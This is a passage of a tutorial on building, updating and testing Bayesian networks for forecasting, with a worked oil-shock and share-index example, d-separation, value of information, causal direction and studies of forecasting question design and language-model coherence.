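# Bayesian networks for forecasting events: how to build, update and test them

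## What a Bayesian network is and what it gives a forecaster

A Bayesian network is a probability model of several uncertain events. It consists of a diagram, in which arrows connect directly related events, and a small table of probabilities for each event. Together they determine the probability of every combination of outcomes, which a forecaster can use to calculate how likely one event is if another happens. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1980s for automated reasoning from uncertain evidence. It suits forecasting because events in markets, politics and the economy depend on one another.

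A list of separate forecasts leaves out how the events depend on each other. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give a simple example. Two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and an investor holds a senior claim on the pair, which fails only if both default. If the defaults are uncorrelated, the claim has a 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, chance of failing. If they are perfectly correlated, so that both bonds default or neither does, the chance is 10%. The forecast for each bond is the same in both cases, yet the investor's risk differs tenfold. Rating agencies faced this problem on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. They had long judged companies' bonds one at a time, but now they had to judge how whole pools of loans would default together.

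The complete remedy would be a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. Four yes-or-no events have 16 combinations, so a forecaster would have to supply 15 numbers (the last follows because all 16 sum to 100%). Twenty events would require more than a million. Most of these numbers would be hard to judge even one at a time. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop the method, remarked in *Bayesian Networks* (1985) that people hesitate over the likelihood of many things being true together. They quickly and reliably judge a short conditional statement, he wrote, such as the chance that a patient with a given disease develops a certain complication. He reported no experiment on this, though most forecasters will probably recognize the difficulty. A Bayesian network builds the joint distribution from these short conditional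 statements.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each uncertain event or hypothesis is a node with a fixed list of possible states. In the simplest case, the event either happens or does not. An arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the forecaster states the child's probabilities conditional on the parent's state. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node, which makes the diagram a directed acyclic graph.

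Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for each combination of its parents' states. If a node has no parents, its table holds only a prior probability, which is the forecaster's probability before taking the evidence into account.

Arrows in a Bayesian network show dependence, and the numbers are in the tables, not on the arrows, where newcomers often look for them. Newcomers also often look for a prior on every node, but the forecaster enters priors only for nodes without parents and calculates the overall probability of every other node. Pearl's early paper *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982) described the prior at the top of the diagram as standing for whatever background knowledge the network leaves out.

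One formula, the product rule, turns the tables into a joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = product over all i of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The vertical bar means "given". To find the probability of one complete course of events, the forecaster looks up the probability of each node's outcome given its parents' outcomes, and multiplies these probabilities together.

### The running example

Suppose a forecaster in January wants to estimate the probability that a share index will end the year down at least 20%. She thinks an oil supply shock could cause this directly, and also through inflation and higher interest rates. All the figures below are invented.

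| Node | Event | Parents | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | An oil supply shock by March | none | 10% |
| I | Inflation above 4% in June | S | 60% if S; 15% if not |
| H | A rate rise by September | I | 70% if I; 10% if not |
| M | The share index ends the year at least 20% down | S and H | 50% if S and H; 30% if S only; 20% if H only; 8% if neither |

There are four arrows: S → I, I → H, S → M and H → M. The tables hold nine numbers, against the fifteen of an unrestricted joint distribution. The saving comes from the arrows that are missing. For any four events whatever, the laws of probability allow this expansion:

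P(S, I, H, M) = P(S) × P(I | S) × P(H | S, I) × P(M | S, I, H)

The four factors need tables of 1, 2, 4 and 8 numbers, which makes fifteen. The forecaster has drawn no arrow from S to H, so she drops S from the third factor and its table shrinks from four numbers to two. She has drawn no arrow from I to M, so the last table shrinks from eight numbers to four. What remains is the product rule for her diagram:

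P(S, I, H, M) = P(S) × P(I | S) × P(H | I) × P(M | S, H)

She needs fewer numbers because she makes two debatable assumptions. One is that the central bank responds to inflation and, once it has the June figure, ignores the oil shock. The other is that inflation affects shares only through the rate rise. The saving grows quickly with the number of events, provided that each node has few parents. *Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991), an introduction for readers who know little probability theory, describes a network of five events that needs 10 numbers instead of 31. With a second copy joined to it, the network needs 21 instead of 1,023.

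The probability of a shock, high inflation, a rate rise and a fall in shares all occurring is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.021, or 2.1%. A forecaster who multiplied the four overall probabilities, as if the events were independent, would get less than 0.06%.

The forecast for the share index follows in three steps. Suppose first that the oil shock happens. Inflation then exceeds 4% with probability 60%, and a rate rise can follow either way:

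P(H | S) = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.46

P(M | S) = 0.46 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.392

Next suppose that there is no shock:

P(H | not S) = 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.19

P(M | not S) = 0.19 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.08 = 0.1028

Finally, weight the two cases by the probability of each:

P(M) = 0.10 × 0.392 + 0.90 × 0.1028 = 0.1317

The overall probability that shares fall is therefore 13.2%. It is 39.2% if there is an oil shock and 10.3% if there is not. A forecaster can calculate this for four nodes with a pocket calculator and use software for larger graphs.

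The same arithmetic gives 19.5% for high inflation and 21.7% for a rate rise. Both figures follow from the tables the forecaster filled in, so she can't choose them separately. If she feels sure that high inflation has a 30% chance, she has to change her tables, for example by keeping the figures for the shock and raising the probability of high inflation without a shock from 15% to about 27%.

### Chain, common cause and common effect

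Two nodes are conditionally independent if, once a forecaster knows the states of certain other nodes, learning the state of one doesn't change her probabilities for the other. In a diagram, she can see where this holds by looking at how the arrows meet at the node in the middle. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, Pearl (1986) distinguished three arrangements of these arrows.

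In a chain, such as S → I → H, one arrow points into the middle node and another points out of it. News of an oil shock raises the probability of a rate rise from 21.7% to 46%. But if the forecaster already knows that June inflation was above 4%, the probability is 70% with or without the shock, because the shock affects the rate rise only through inflation.

In the common-cause pattern, both arrows leave the middle node. Suppose the two bonds have a common parent, a recession with a probability of 20%, and each bond defaults with probability 30% in a recession and 5% otherwise (these figures too are invented). Each bond has a 10% chance of default overall. The defaults are independent both within a recession and outside one, but the probability that both bonds default is 0.20 × 0.30² + 0.80 × 0.05² = 0.02, twice the probability for unrelated bonds. An investor who hears only that one bond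 has defaulted should double her probability for the other, from 10% to 20%, because the news makes a recession more likely. If she already knew whether there was a recession, the news should not change her probability.

A forecaster who overlooks a common cause can be far too confident. Just before the 2016 US presidential election, Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium's forecasts, gave Hillary Clinton a 93% chance of winning. Polls in many states can err in the same direction, and Wang had allowed for less than one percentage point of such shared error. He later wrote that allowing for two points, roughly the actual error, would have put Clinton's chance at 68%. In a Bayesian network, which Wang did not use, the shared polling error would be a parent of the result in every state.

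The common-effect pattern, in which both arrows point into the middle node, works the other way round, and people find it the least intuitive. The two causes start out independent and become dependent once the forecaster learns something about their effect. In the earlier example of two bonds with unrelated defaults, the junior claim on the pair fails if either bond defaults. Coval and colleagues put the probability of this at 19%. Before any news, learning that bond A had defaulted would not change the probability that bond B defaults. If the investor learns that the junior claim has failed, the probability that bond A defaulted rises from 10% to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%. If she then learns that bond B defaulted, which fully explains the failure, the probability for bond A falls back to 10%. If she learns instead that bond B survived, she can be certain that bond A defaulted.

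This is usually called explaining away. In Pearl's example, Mr. Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing, then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The earthquake could also have set off the alarm, so a burglary becomes less likely, even though earthquakes and burglaries are unrelated. The strength of the effect depends on the network's probability tables. In Charniak's network, a dog may be out in the yard because the family has left or because it has bowel trouble. If the dog is outside, the probability of bowel trouble is about 2.5%. Learning that the family is at home raises it only to 3.2%, because this dog is often out for no particular reason.

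These patterns combine into a test for diagrams of any size. Two nodes are independent, given what the forecaster knows, if every route between them is blocked. A chain or a common cause blocks a route when she knows the state of the middle node. A common effect blocks a route as long as she knows neither its state nor that of any node further down the arrows from it. (The literature calls the test d-separation.)

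In the running example, inflation and the share index are connected by one route through the oil shock (S), their common cause, and another through the rate rise (H), the middle of a chain. Knowing whether the shock happened blocks only the first route, so inflation still helps to predict shares. If the forecaster also knows whether rates rose, both routes are blocked and inflation adds no further information about shares.

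The oil shock and the rate rise are both causes of the fall in shares, but they are not independent, because inflation connects them. They become independent once the forecaster knows that inflation exceeded 4%. If she then learns that shares fell, evidence for one cause can lower the probability of the other, an effect called explaining away. For example, if all she knows the following January is that inflation was high and shares fell by 20% or more, the probability that there was a rate rise is 82.2%. When she learns that there was also an oil shock, that probability drops to 79.5%, because the shock accounts for some of the fall in shares.

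### Where the method came from

In an encyclopedia entry, *Bayesian Networks* (2011), Pearl traced these diagrams to work in the late 1970s on how readers combine their expectations about meaning with the evidence on the page. Artificial intelligence in the early 1980s relied on expert systems, programs built from long lists of if-then rules. Pearl recalled in Communications of the ACM that these systems were brittle, and that when one gave a wrong answer, it was hard to find the rule at fault. Probability was out of favour because the size of a full joint distribution grows exponentially with the number of variables. Pearl's 1982 paper avoided this problem for trees, diagrams in which no node has more than one parent. Kim and Pearl, in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*, extended the scheme to events with several causes, and by 1985 Pearl was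 using the name Bayesian networks. By 1990, forecasters had built such a network for the price of oil. In a recent variant, *ANCHOR* (2026), a language model proposes the factors and supplies the starting probabilities.

### What the graph adds to a list of separate forecasts

One benefit of a Bayesian network is coherence, which means that at least one joint distribution fits all the forecasts. Forecasts made one at a time can easily be incoherent, and the problem is often hard to see. Charniak gives the example of two events with P(a | b) = 0.7, P(b | a) = 0.3 and P(b) = 0.5. These numbers imply that P(a) is 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 1.17, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. Adding more pairwise judgments does not solve the problem. Pearl pointed out that joint probabilities for all three pairs among three events will normally contradict one another, while probabilities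 for only two of the pairs leave some questions unanswered. The tables of a Bayesian network avoid both problems. If the probabilities in each row sum to 100%, the tables define exactly one joint distribution, even if the forecaster chose the numbers carelessly.

Incoherence is common, even where money is at stake. On Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, the prices of all the outcomes of one event should sum to $1. Prices in different markets also constrain each other. For example, a team cannot be more likely to win by two goals than to win. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million in profit by exploiting violations of these constraints within and between markets that closed in the year to April 2025.

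Language models, which many people now consult for forecasts, have the same weakness. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen of them for probabilities about stock returns, with each question in a separate session. They treated the answers as betting odds and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. A theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that this profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. One model gave 40% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the two ranges combined. Average guaranteed profits ran from 0.2% of the stake for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. Separate forecasts handle dependence between events worst. For the most coherent model, questions about two stocks jointly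 added another 0.24 percentage points, more than its entire figure in the basic test on one stock.

Forecasts can be coherent and still inaccurate. A network with bad probabilities in its tables will give bad forecasts that are consistent with one another. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Among their fifteen models, the more coherent ones tended to have better Brier scores (the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened, coded 0 or 1), but this may only mean that better models are better at both coherence and accuracy.

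A network also gives conditional probabilities, which a list of overall probabilities does not. Suppose the forecaster in the running example had published only her four overall probabilities, 10%, 19.5%, 21.7% and 13.2%. A pension fund that wanted to know how likely shares were to fall after an oil shock could not work it out from these, because a 10% chance of a shock and a 13.2% chance of a fall are compatible both with shares never falling after a shock and with their always falling. The network puts the probability of a fall after a shock at 39.2%. If a shock occurs, the forecaster does not need to rewrite her tables, because they already cover that case.

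The last advantage is that the diagram shows the forecaster's reasons and which ones are missing, whereas a bare forecast of 13.2% gives a critic only a number to examine. An economist may object that high inflation hurts shares even when the central bank does nothing. The forecaster can account for this by adding an arrow from I to M, which requires four more numbers. Another colleague may accept the diagram and every table except the first, and put the chance of an oil shock at 20% instead of 10%. Her forecast for the fall in shares must then be 16.1%. If she thinks it should be 30%, she also disagrees with at least one of the other eight numbers or with the arrows, and she and the forecaster can go through the network to find where they differ.

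## Choosing the events and hypotheses

The four events in the running example already have dates and thresholds. Most forecasters start with something vaguer, such as a worry about "a market crisis". Two people might both put the chance of a crisis at 20%, watch shares fall by 15%, and then disagree about whether a crisis had happened, so nobody could judge how good their forecasts were.

A vague worry usually covers several events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* discusses a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. For a market crisis, the questions might cover a large fall in a share index, the failure of a big bank and a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs. Each of these events can become a node once the forecaster has defined it.

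### Definitions that settle the question

Decision analysts check a definition by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but makes no judgments. The definition is good enough if she could give the answer without asking what the question means. Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein described this test in a 1972 paper that Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). The closing price of durum wheat in Chicago on June 30, 1975 passes the test, but "the price of wheat in 1974" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what kind of wheat, how much of it, on which day and at which exchange.

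In practice, a definition needs a condition, a period and a source that will settle the matter. The forecaster in the running example might write hers like this:

| Node | Condition and period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| S | World crude oil output in January, February or March is at least 3 million barrels a day below December's | First monthly estimates of the International Energy Agency |
| I | Consumer prices in June are more than 4% higher than a year earlier | The statistics office's first release, in July |
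| H | The central bank raises its main interest rate after that release and by September 30 | The bank's announcements |
| M | The index's last close of the year is at least 20% below its last close of the year before | The exchange's closing prices |

The third row includes dates because the short label, "A rate rise by September", would also cover a rise in February, months before anyone knows the June inflation figure. The arrow from inflation to the rate rise would then run backwards in time. Under the definition in the last row, M has not happened if the index falls 25% by October but recovers by December.

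Even a precise question can be impossible to resolve if its source does not publish the data. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions, and an expert forecaster checked a random 100. Three had no valid answer, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data and two because the named source did not publish the figure. The forecasting platform Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. A forecaster can avoid some of these failures by naming a second source in advance and saying whether later revisions count.

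It can be hard to establish that something did not happen. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to settle forecasting questions, including whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents got this one wrong, because a lack of search results does not prove that nothing happened. News coverage is enough to rule out a war, but for an obscure event the forecaster needs a complete official record. She can also give two colleagues her definition of the event and see whether they agree on which borderline outcomes meet it. In Bosse and colleagues' study, three runs of the same AI model disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions.

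A definition can also include the effect the network is meant to forecast. If the forecaster defined S as "an oil disruption serious enough to push inflation above 4%", high inflation would follow from S by definition, and the 60% in her table would make no sense. Defining S by the price of oil creates a subtler problem, because a booming economy can also raise the price, and a boom affects shares very differently from a loss of supply.

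Spetzler and Staël von Holstein add that an uncertain event must not be something the user of the forecast decides. A pension fund can treat the rate rise as uncertain, but a member of the central bank's rate committee has some control over the rise and so needs a different model.

### States that cover every case exactly once

Kjærulff and Madsen (2012), in *Bayesian networks and influence diagrams*, require each node to have a finite set of mutually exclusive states. The states must also cover every possibility, since their probabilities sum to 100%. A well-defined yes-or-no event meets both conditions.

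The states in longer lists often overlap. Over a whole summer, more than one of "raises rates", "holds rates" and "cuts rates" could be true, because the bank could raise rates in July and cut them in September. The forecaster can ask instead whether the rate on September 30 is higher than, equal to or lower than it was on a given day in July. A node for the cause of a fall in shares, with the states "oil", "interest rates" and "bank failures", has a worse problem, because all three may contribute. Three yes-or-no nodes would work better.

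A node's list of states can also leave out possible outcomes. If a node for the next head of the central bank lists three candidates, it needs a fourth state, "someone else". Otherwise, the forecaster must divide 100% of the probability among the three and leave none for anyone else. However, it is hard to judge how share prices would react to an unnamed person.

### Outcomes, hypotheses and indicators

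The outcome node represents the event the user wants to forecast, here the fall in shares. A hypothesis node represents a claim that may never be settled publicly, such as that the central bank has privately decided to tolerate inflation of up to 5%. Indicator nodes represent observable events, such as votes and speeches by the bank's officials, whose probabilities depend on the hypothesis or that change the probability of the outcome.

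Kipersztok's *Requirements for Developing Strategic Decision Facilitation and Event Prediction Tools* describes Boeing software that helps analysts build such models. One version assessed the hypothesis that Iran was building a nuclear weapon, using evidence from a collection of documents. The software prompts users to record the assumptions behind each concept, along with relevant names, places and dates.

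A hypothesis doesn't need a public source, but it should still pass the clairvoyant test. "The government has ordered its scientists to build a weapon" passes even if outsiders never learn the truth, but "The government has hostile intentions" fails because the clairvoyant would have to decide what counts as hostile. Nobody can score a forecast of an unobserved hypothesis, so its only use in the network is to improve forecasts of observable events.

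### Cutting prices and other quantities into bands

Share prices and inflation can take any value in a range, but an ordinary probability table needs a short list of states. The forecaster therefore cuts the range into bands and loses the differences within each band. In M, a fall of 21% counts the same as a fall of 60%, and a fall of 19% counts the same as a gain of 30%. This may suit a fund that breaches a rule at exactly 20%, but a fund estimating its expected loss needs more detail.

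The cut-off also changes the probability of a crash. Suppose the forecaster's view of the index's return over the year is a normal distribution with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points. The chance of a fall of at least 20% is then 13.2%, as in her network. Moving the cut-off from 25% to 15% would more than double the chance of a crash, from 8.9% to 18.8%, even though her view of the index's return stayed the same.

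Bands in the middle of a network can cause errors that are harder to notice. In the running example, high inflation gives a rate rise a 70% chance with or without an oil shock. But inflation above 4% might be 4.1% or 8%. Suppose that a rate rise has a 60% chance when inflation is between 4% and 6%, and a 91% chance when it is higher. Suppose also that when inflation is high, it exceeds 6% in 60% of cases with a shock but only 20% of cases without one. (These figures are invented too, and they average out to the original 70%.) The chance of a rate rise is then about 79% after a shock and 66% without one. The shock still helps to predict the rate rise, even though the bank ignores it, because it helps to predict whether inflation is above 6%, which the wide band doesn't record.

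A third band would solve this, but here it would raise the forecast for shares after a shock only from 39.2% to 40.2%, so the forecaster can reasonably keep two bands.

Software can choose the cut-offs if there is enough historical data. In *Learning Discrete Bayesian Networks from Continuous Data*, Chen, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2015) present a method that chooses them while searching for the network's arrows. They warn that the choice strongly affects a network's accuracy, speed and interpretability. A forecaster working by judgment should probably place cut-offs where behaviour changes, for example at the central bank's inflation target or at a price that triggers repayment of a loan.

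A quantity is easiest to keep continuous when it has no children, because then no other table depends on its bands. Keeping it continuous is also worthwhile when users care about different thresholds. Metaculus has a question format with a yes-or-no parent and a continuous child. Forecasters draw one probability curve assuming the parent event happens and another assuming it does not. For M, the forecaster would draw four curves, one for each combination of S and H, and could read off the chance of a fall of any size. A continuous quantity in the middle of the network is harder, because the forecaster then needs a formula for how its children depend on its value.

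### Which nodes to include

A node is worth including if learning its state would change the forecast enough to matter. Decision analysts measure how much it matters in money, using the expected value of information. This is the payoff a decision maker can expect if she learns the node's state before choosing, minus the payoff she can expect if she chooses without knowing it.

In a 1967 paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Ronald Howard calculated what information was worth to a company bidding on a contract. The company knew neither its own costs nor the lowest rival bid, and its expected profit was 27/96 in Howard's units. Learning its costs before bidding would add only 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 from adding the separate gains, so a forecaster who judges nodes one at a time can undervalue a combination.

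Suppose a fall in shares would cost a pension fund $100 million, and it can insure against the whole loss for $20 million. With a 13.2% chance of a fall, the expected loss is $13.2 million, so the fund does not insure. If it first learns of an oil shock, the expected loss rises to $39.2 million, and insuring saves $19.2 million. If it learns that there was no shock, it still does not insure. The chance of a shock is 10%, so knowing S in advance is worth 0.10 × $19.2 million, or $1.92 million. This assumes that insurance costs the same after a shock, which is optimistic. If insurance cost $45 million, the fund would not buy it even after a shock, so knowing S would be worth nothing to this decision, even though it would change the forecast.

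Forecasters often don't know what decisions their readers face, and have to measure the movement of the forecast itself. The upward and downward moves, weighted by their probabilities, always cancel out, so the forecaster averages their sizes. For S, the forecast rises by 26.0 points with probability 10% or falls by 2.9 points with probability 90%:

0.10 × 26.0 + 0.90 × 2.9 = 5.2 percentage points

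McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used another measure, the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that the answer should remove. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 when she gives even odds. For the 13.2% forecast it is 0.5621. It would be 0.9661 after a shock and 0.4778 without one, which gives an expected value of 0.10 × 0.9661 + 0.90 × 0.4778 = 0.5266. Learning S should therefore remove 0.0355 / 0.5621, or 6.3%, of the uncertainty about M. The same calculations for the other nodes give:

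| Node | Chance of M if the event happens | Chance of M if not | Average move (points) | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, oil shock | 39.2% | 10.3% | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| I, inflation | 24.9% | 10.3% | 4.6 | 3.3% |
| H, rate rise | 26.4% | 9.5% | 5.7 | 4.7% |

The two measures rank the nodes differently. The rate rise moves the forecast further on average, while the oil shock removes more uncertainty, because entropy gives more weight to rare but large changes. The oil shock also has the larger expected improvement in the Brier score.

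Inflation ranks last on both measures and adds nothing once the forecaster knows S and H. She should still keep it, because the shock leads to a rate rise through inflation and the inflation figure arrives before the bank acts. A common cause that nobody will observe in time, such as the recession behind two bond defaults, can also belong in a network because it makes other events depend on each other.

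### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether this way of thinking produces better questions. Their diagrams, which they called conditional trees, are a simplified kind of Bayesian network. The outcome was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

The researchers spent about an hour interviewing each of 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). They asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change the person's forecast. A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria, adjusting thresholds where the answer would otherwise have been nearly certain. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers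 used these quick judgments, along with rankings by colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a shorter list for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question.

In the superforecasters' ratings, nine of the 13 interview-based questions scored higher than all ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold Markets. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The top interview question removed 6.34% of the uncertainty, about as much as the oil shock does in the running example, and the best platform question removed 0.28%.

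The comparison favours the interviews somewhat, since the platforms had not chosen their questions to shed light on extinction. The averages depend on very few people. The second-ranked question was whether AI systems would shut many people out of things like voting or their bank accounts by 2030. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without that answer, the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The scores also measure only how far people expect to change their minds, and no one can yet check whether they will or should.

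The value of a question also depended on who was asked. Eleven experts who were worried about AI gave their highest score, 14.7%, to the question of whether the world would still lack a capable and demonstrably safe general AI in 2070. The superforecasters gave it 0.37%. The essay *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using such differences by having a forecaster take someone else's breakdown of a problem and enter her own probabilities.

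Many of the study's questions combined several conditions. The superforecasters' top question required both that AI unintentionally kill more than a million people and that a panel of experts later find that the world's response had not reduced the risk. In a network, these conditions should be separate nodes. Together, the two nodes provide at least as much information as the combined question, and the forecaster can update as soon as the first event happens.

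### When to stop adding nodes

Breaking a question into a few subquestions probably improves accuracy. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. When they also gave the forecasting model research and forecasts on the subquestions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The extra research took place two days after the original, so fresher news may account for part of the gain.

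However, adding nodes does not always improve a network. Kipersztok cites psychological experiments from the 1960s in which extra variables made experts more confident but not necessarily more accurate. Each extra yes-or-no parent also doubles the size of its child's table unless the forecaster uses a shortcut. The Boeing software lets users record any number of concepts but builds each question's network from only the relevant ones. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein advise starting with a rough model and adding detail only while the improvement is worth the effort. In the running example, a node for the weather in the Gulf of Mexico might shift the chance of an oil shock from 10% to 12%. That would raise the forecast for shares by about 0.6 points, which is too little to justify another node.

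## Drawing the arrows: dependence, cause and time

Once the events have dates and definitions, the forecaster can decide which to connect. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) describes a procedure that works for any set of events. The forecaster first puts the events in some order. For each event, she asks which earlier events would still change her probability for it if she already knew how the other earlier events had turned out. Those events become its parents.

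In the running example, she orders the events by date. An oil shock would raise her probability of high inflation, so she draws S → I. Once she knew the June inflation figure, news of the shock would not change her probability of a rate rise, so I is the only parent of H. To estimate the probability of a fall in shares, she needs to know about both the shock and the rate rise, but inflation would add nothing further, so she draws S → M and H → M.

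*A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions that the finished graph must meet. Once the forecaster knows the values of a node's parents, no other node should help her predict it, except those further down the arrows from it. Removing any arrow should also imply an independence that she does not believe in. If she is unsure about an arrow, she should usually draw it, because an unnecessary arrow only gives her more numbers to estimate, while a missing one can make the forecast wrong.

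### Why causes should come before effects

The procedure gives a correct graph for any order, but some orders need many more arrows. Suppose the forecaster works backwards, from M to H to I to S. A fall in shares changes the probability that there was a rate rise, so she needs M → H. Inflation depends on the rate rise and also on the fall in shares, which is a sign of an oil shock. The oil shock depends on all three of the other events. The resulting graph has six arrows and needs 15 numbers, as many as the unrestricted joint distribution. The original order needed only four arrows and nine numbers. Some of the 15 would also be very hard to judge, such as the probability of an oil shock in the winter given that inflation stayed low, rates rose and shares fell.

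Heckerman's credit-card fraud example has five variables: whether a purchase is fraudulent, whether someone bought gas with the card in the past 24 hours, whether someone bought jewelry with it in that time, and the cardholder's age and sex. Adding the variables to the graph in one order, starting with fraud, takes four arrows, while another order, ending with fraud, takes all ten possible arrows. Trying all 120 possible orders is unattractive, so Heckerman recommends drawing an arrow from each cause to its immediate effects instead. He argues that people find it easy to name causes and that this method almost always produces a correct graph.

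A network needs fewer arrows when variables are added in causal order, because once an event's immediate causes are known, its more distant causes are usually irrelevant to its probability. A forecaster who adds a common effect before its causes has to draw an extra arrow between those causes, because they become dependent once the effect is known ("explaining away").

Tables also need fewer changes when the arrows run from cause to effect. If the forecaster replaces S → I with I → S, she must enter 19.5% for high inflation, 30.8% for an oil shock if inflation is high and 5.0% if it is not, to keep the same joint distribution. Then a war breaks out near an oilfield, and she doubles her probability of a shock to 20%. She has to change only one number in her original graph, but all three in the reversed graph, to 24%, 50% and 10.5%, even though her view of how oil affects inflation hasn't changed.

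An arrow does not have to represent a cause, however. In the earlier example of two bonds that a recession can push into default, a forecaster could leave out the recession and draw an arrow from bond A to bond B. She would enter a 20% chance that B defaults if A does and 8.9% if A does not, and her forecasts for the two bonds would be correct. But she could not use the arrow to predict what would happen to B if a government rescued the company behind A.

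### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

The graphs with S → I and I → S fit any set of records equally well, because both give the same probability to every combination of outcomes. For an oil shock together with high inflation, for example, the calculations are

P(S) × P(I | S) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

P(I) × P(S | I) = 0.195 × 0.308 = 0.06

Kitson and colleagues give a rule for recognizing such graphs, which Verma and Pearl proved in 1990. Two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of nodes and contain the same common effects, counting only those whose causes have no arrow between them. In the running example, M is such an effect because S and H both point to it and have no arrow between them. The directions of S → M and H → M can therefore be learned from data. The other two arrows could form S → I → H, S ← I → H or S ← I ← H, and records of these four events can't show which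 is right, however many there are.

The dates in the events' definitions can determine which way the arrows point. Scutari, Graafland and Gutiérrez point out in *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures* (2018) that a known order leaves only one possible direction for each arrow. This is another reason to give every event a date. However, dates cannot show that the earlier event caused the later one, because both may have a common cause.

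### Seeing and doing

The choice among the three equivalent graphs doesn't matter for a forecast, but it matters a great deal to someone who can change events. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie distinguish "seeing", which means predicting from observations, from "doing", which means predicting the results of an action.

Suppose the forecaster learns only that the central bank has raised rates. A rise has a 46% chance after an oil shock and 19% without one, so the news makes a shock more likely:

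P(S | H) = 0.10 × 0.46 / 0.217 = 0.212

A rate rise leaves shares with a 50% chance of a fall if there was a shock and 20% if there was not:

P(M | H) = 0.212 × 0.50 + 0.788 × 0.20 = 0.264

Now suppose that the bank raised rates for reasons unrelated to anything else in the network. In the extreme case, its committee drew lots. The rise is then no sign of high inflation or of an oil shock. To represent this, the forecaster deletes the arrow from I to H, sets H to "rise" and leaves every other table alone. The oil shock keeps its prior probability of 10%:

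P(M | do(H)) = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.230

The word "do" marks an action. The chance of a fall in shares is 26.4% after an observed rise and 23.0% after an imposed one. The forecaster needs the 26.4%, because she wants to know what to expect now that the bank has acted. A member of the bank's committee deciding how a rise would affect shares needs the 23.0%.

The same calculation without a rate rise gives 9.5% for seeing and 10.2% for doing. In the historical record, the chance of a fall in shares would therefore be 16.8 percentage points higher in years with a rate rise, but the rise itself would account for only 12.8 points. A policymaker who relied on the record alone would overestimate the harm by almost a third. The discrepancy disappears if she knows whether there was an oil shock, because the chance of a fall after a rise is then 50% with a shock and 20% without one, whatever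 the reason for the rise. If she has no record of oil shocks, she can compare years with similar inflation instead, which in this network also gives 23.0% for doing.

The choice between equivalent graphs affects this answer. If the true pattern were S ← I ← H, nothing in the network would cause the rate rise, and imposing one would give the same answer as observing one, 26.4%. A policymaker needs to know the causal directions, which she has to get from dates, experiments or knowledge of how the economy works.

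In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander describes the same problem in questions about elections. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory does no harm, because a bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and last into 2027. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could separate the election's effect from this correlation by making forecasts for every combination of ten or so background conditions, which would be far too much work for people. This works only if the conditions include the common causes and exclude anything the election changes, such as later tax rates, because holding those fixed would hide part of the election's effect.

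Causal forecasts are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times.

### Feedback and time

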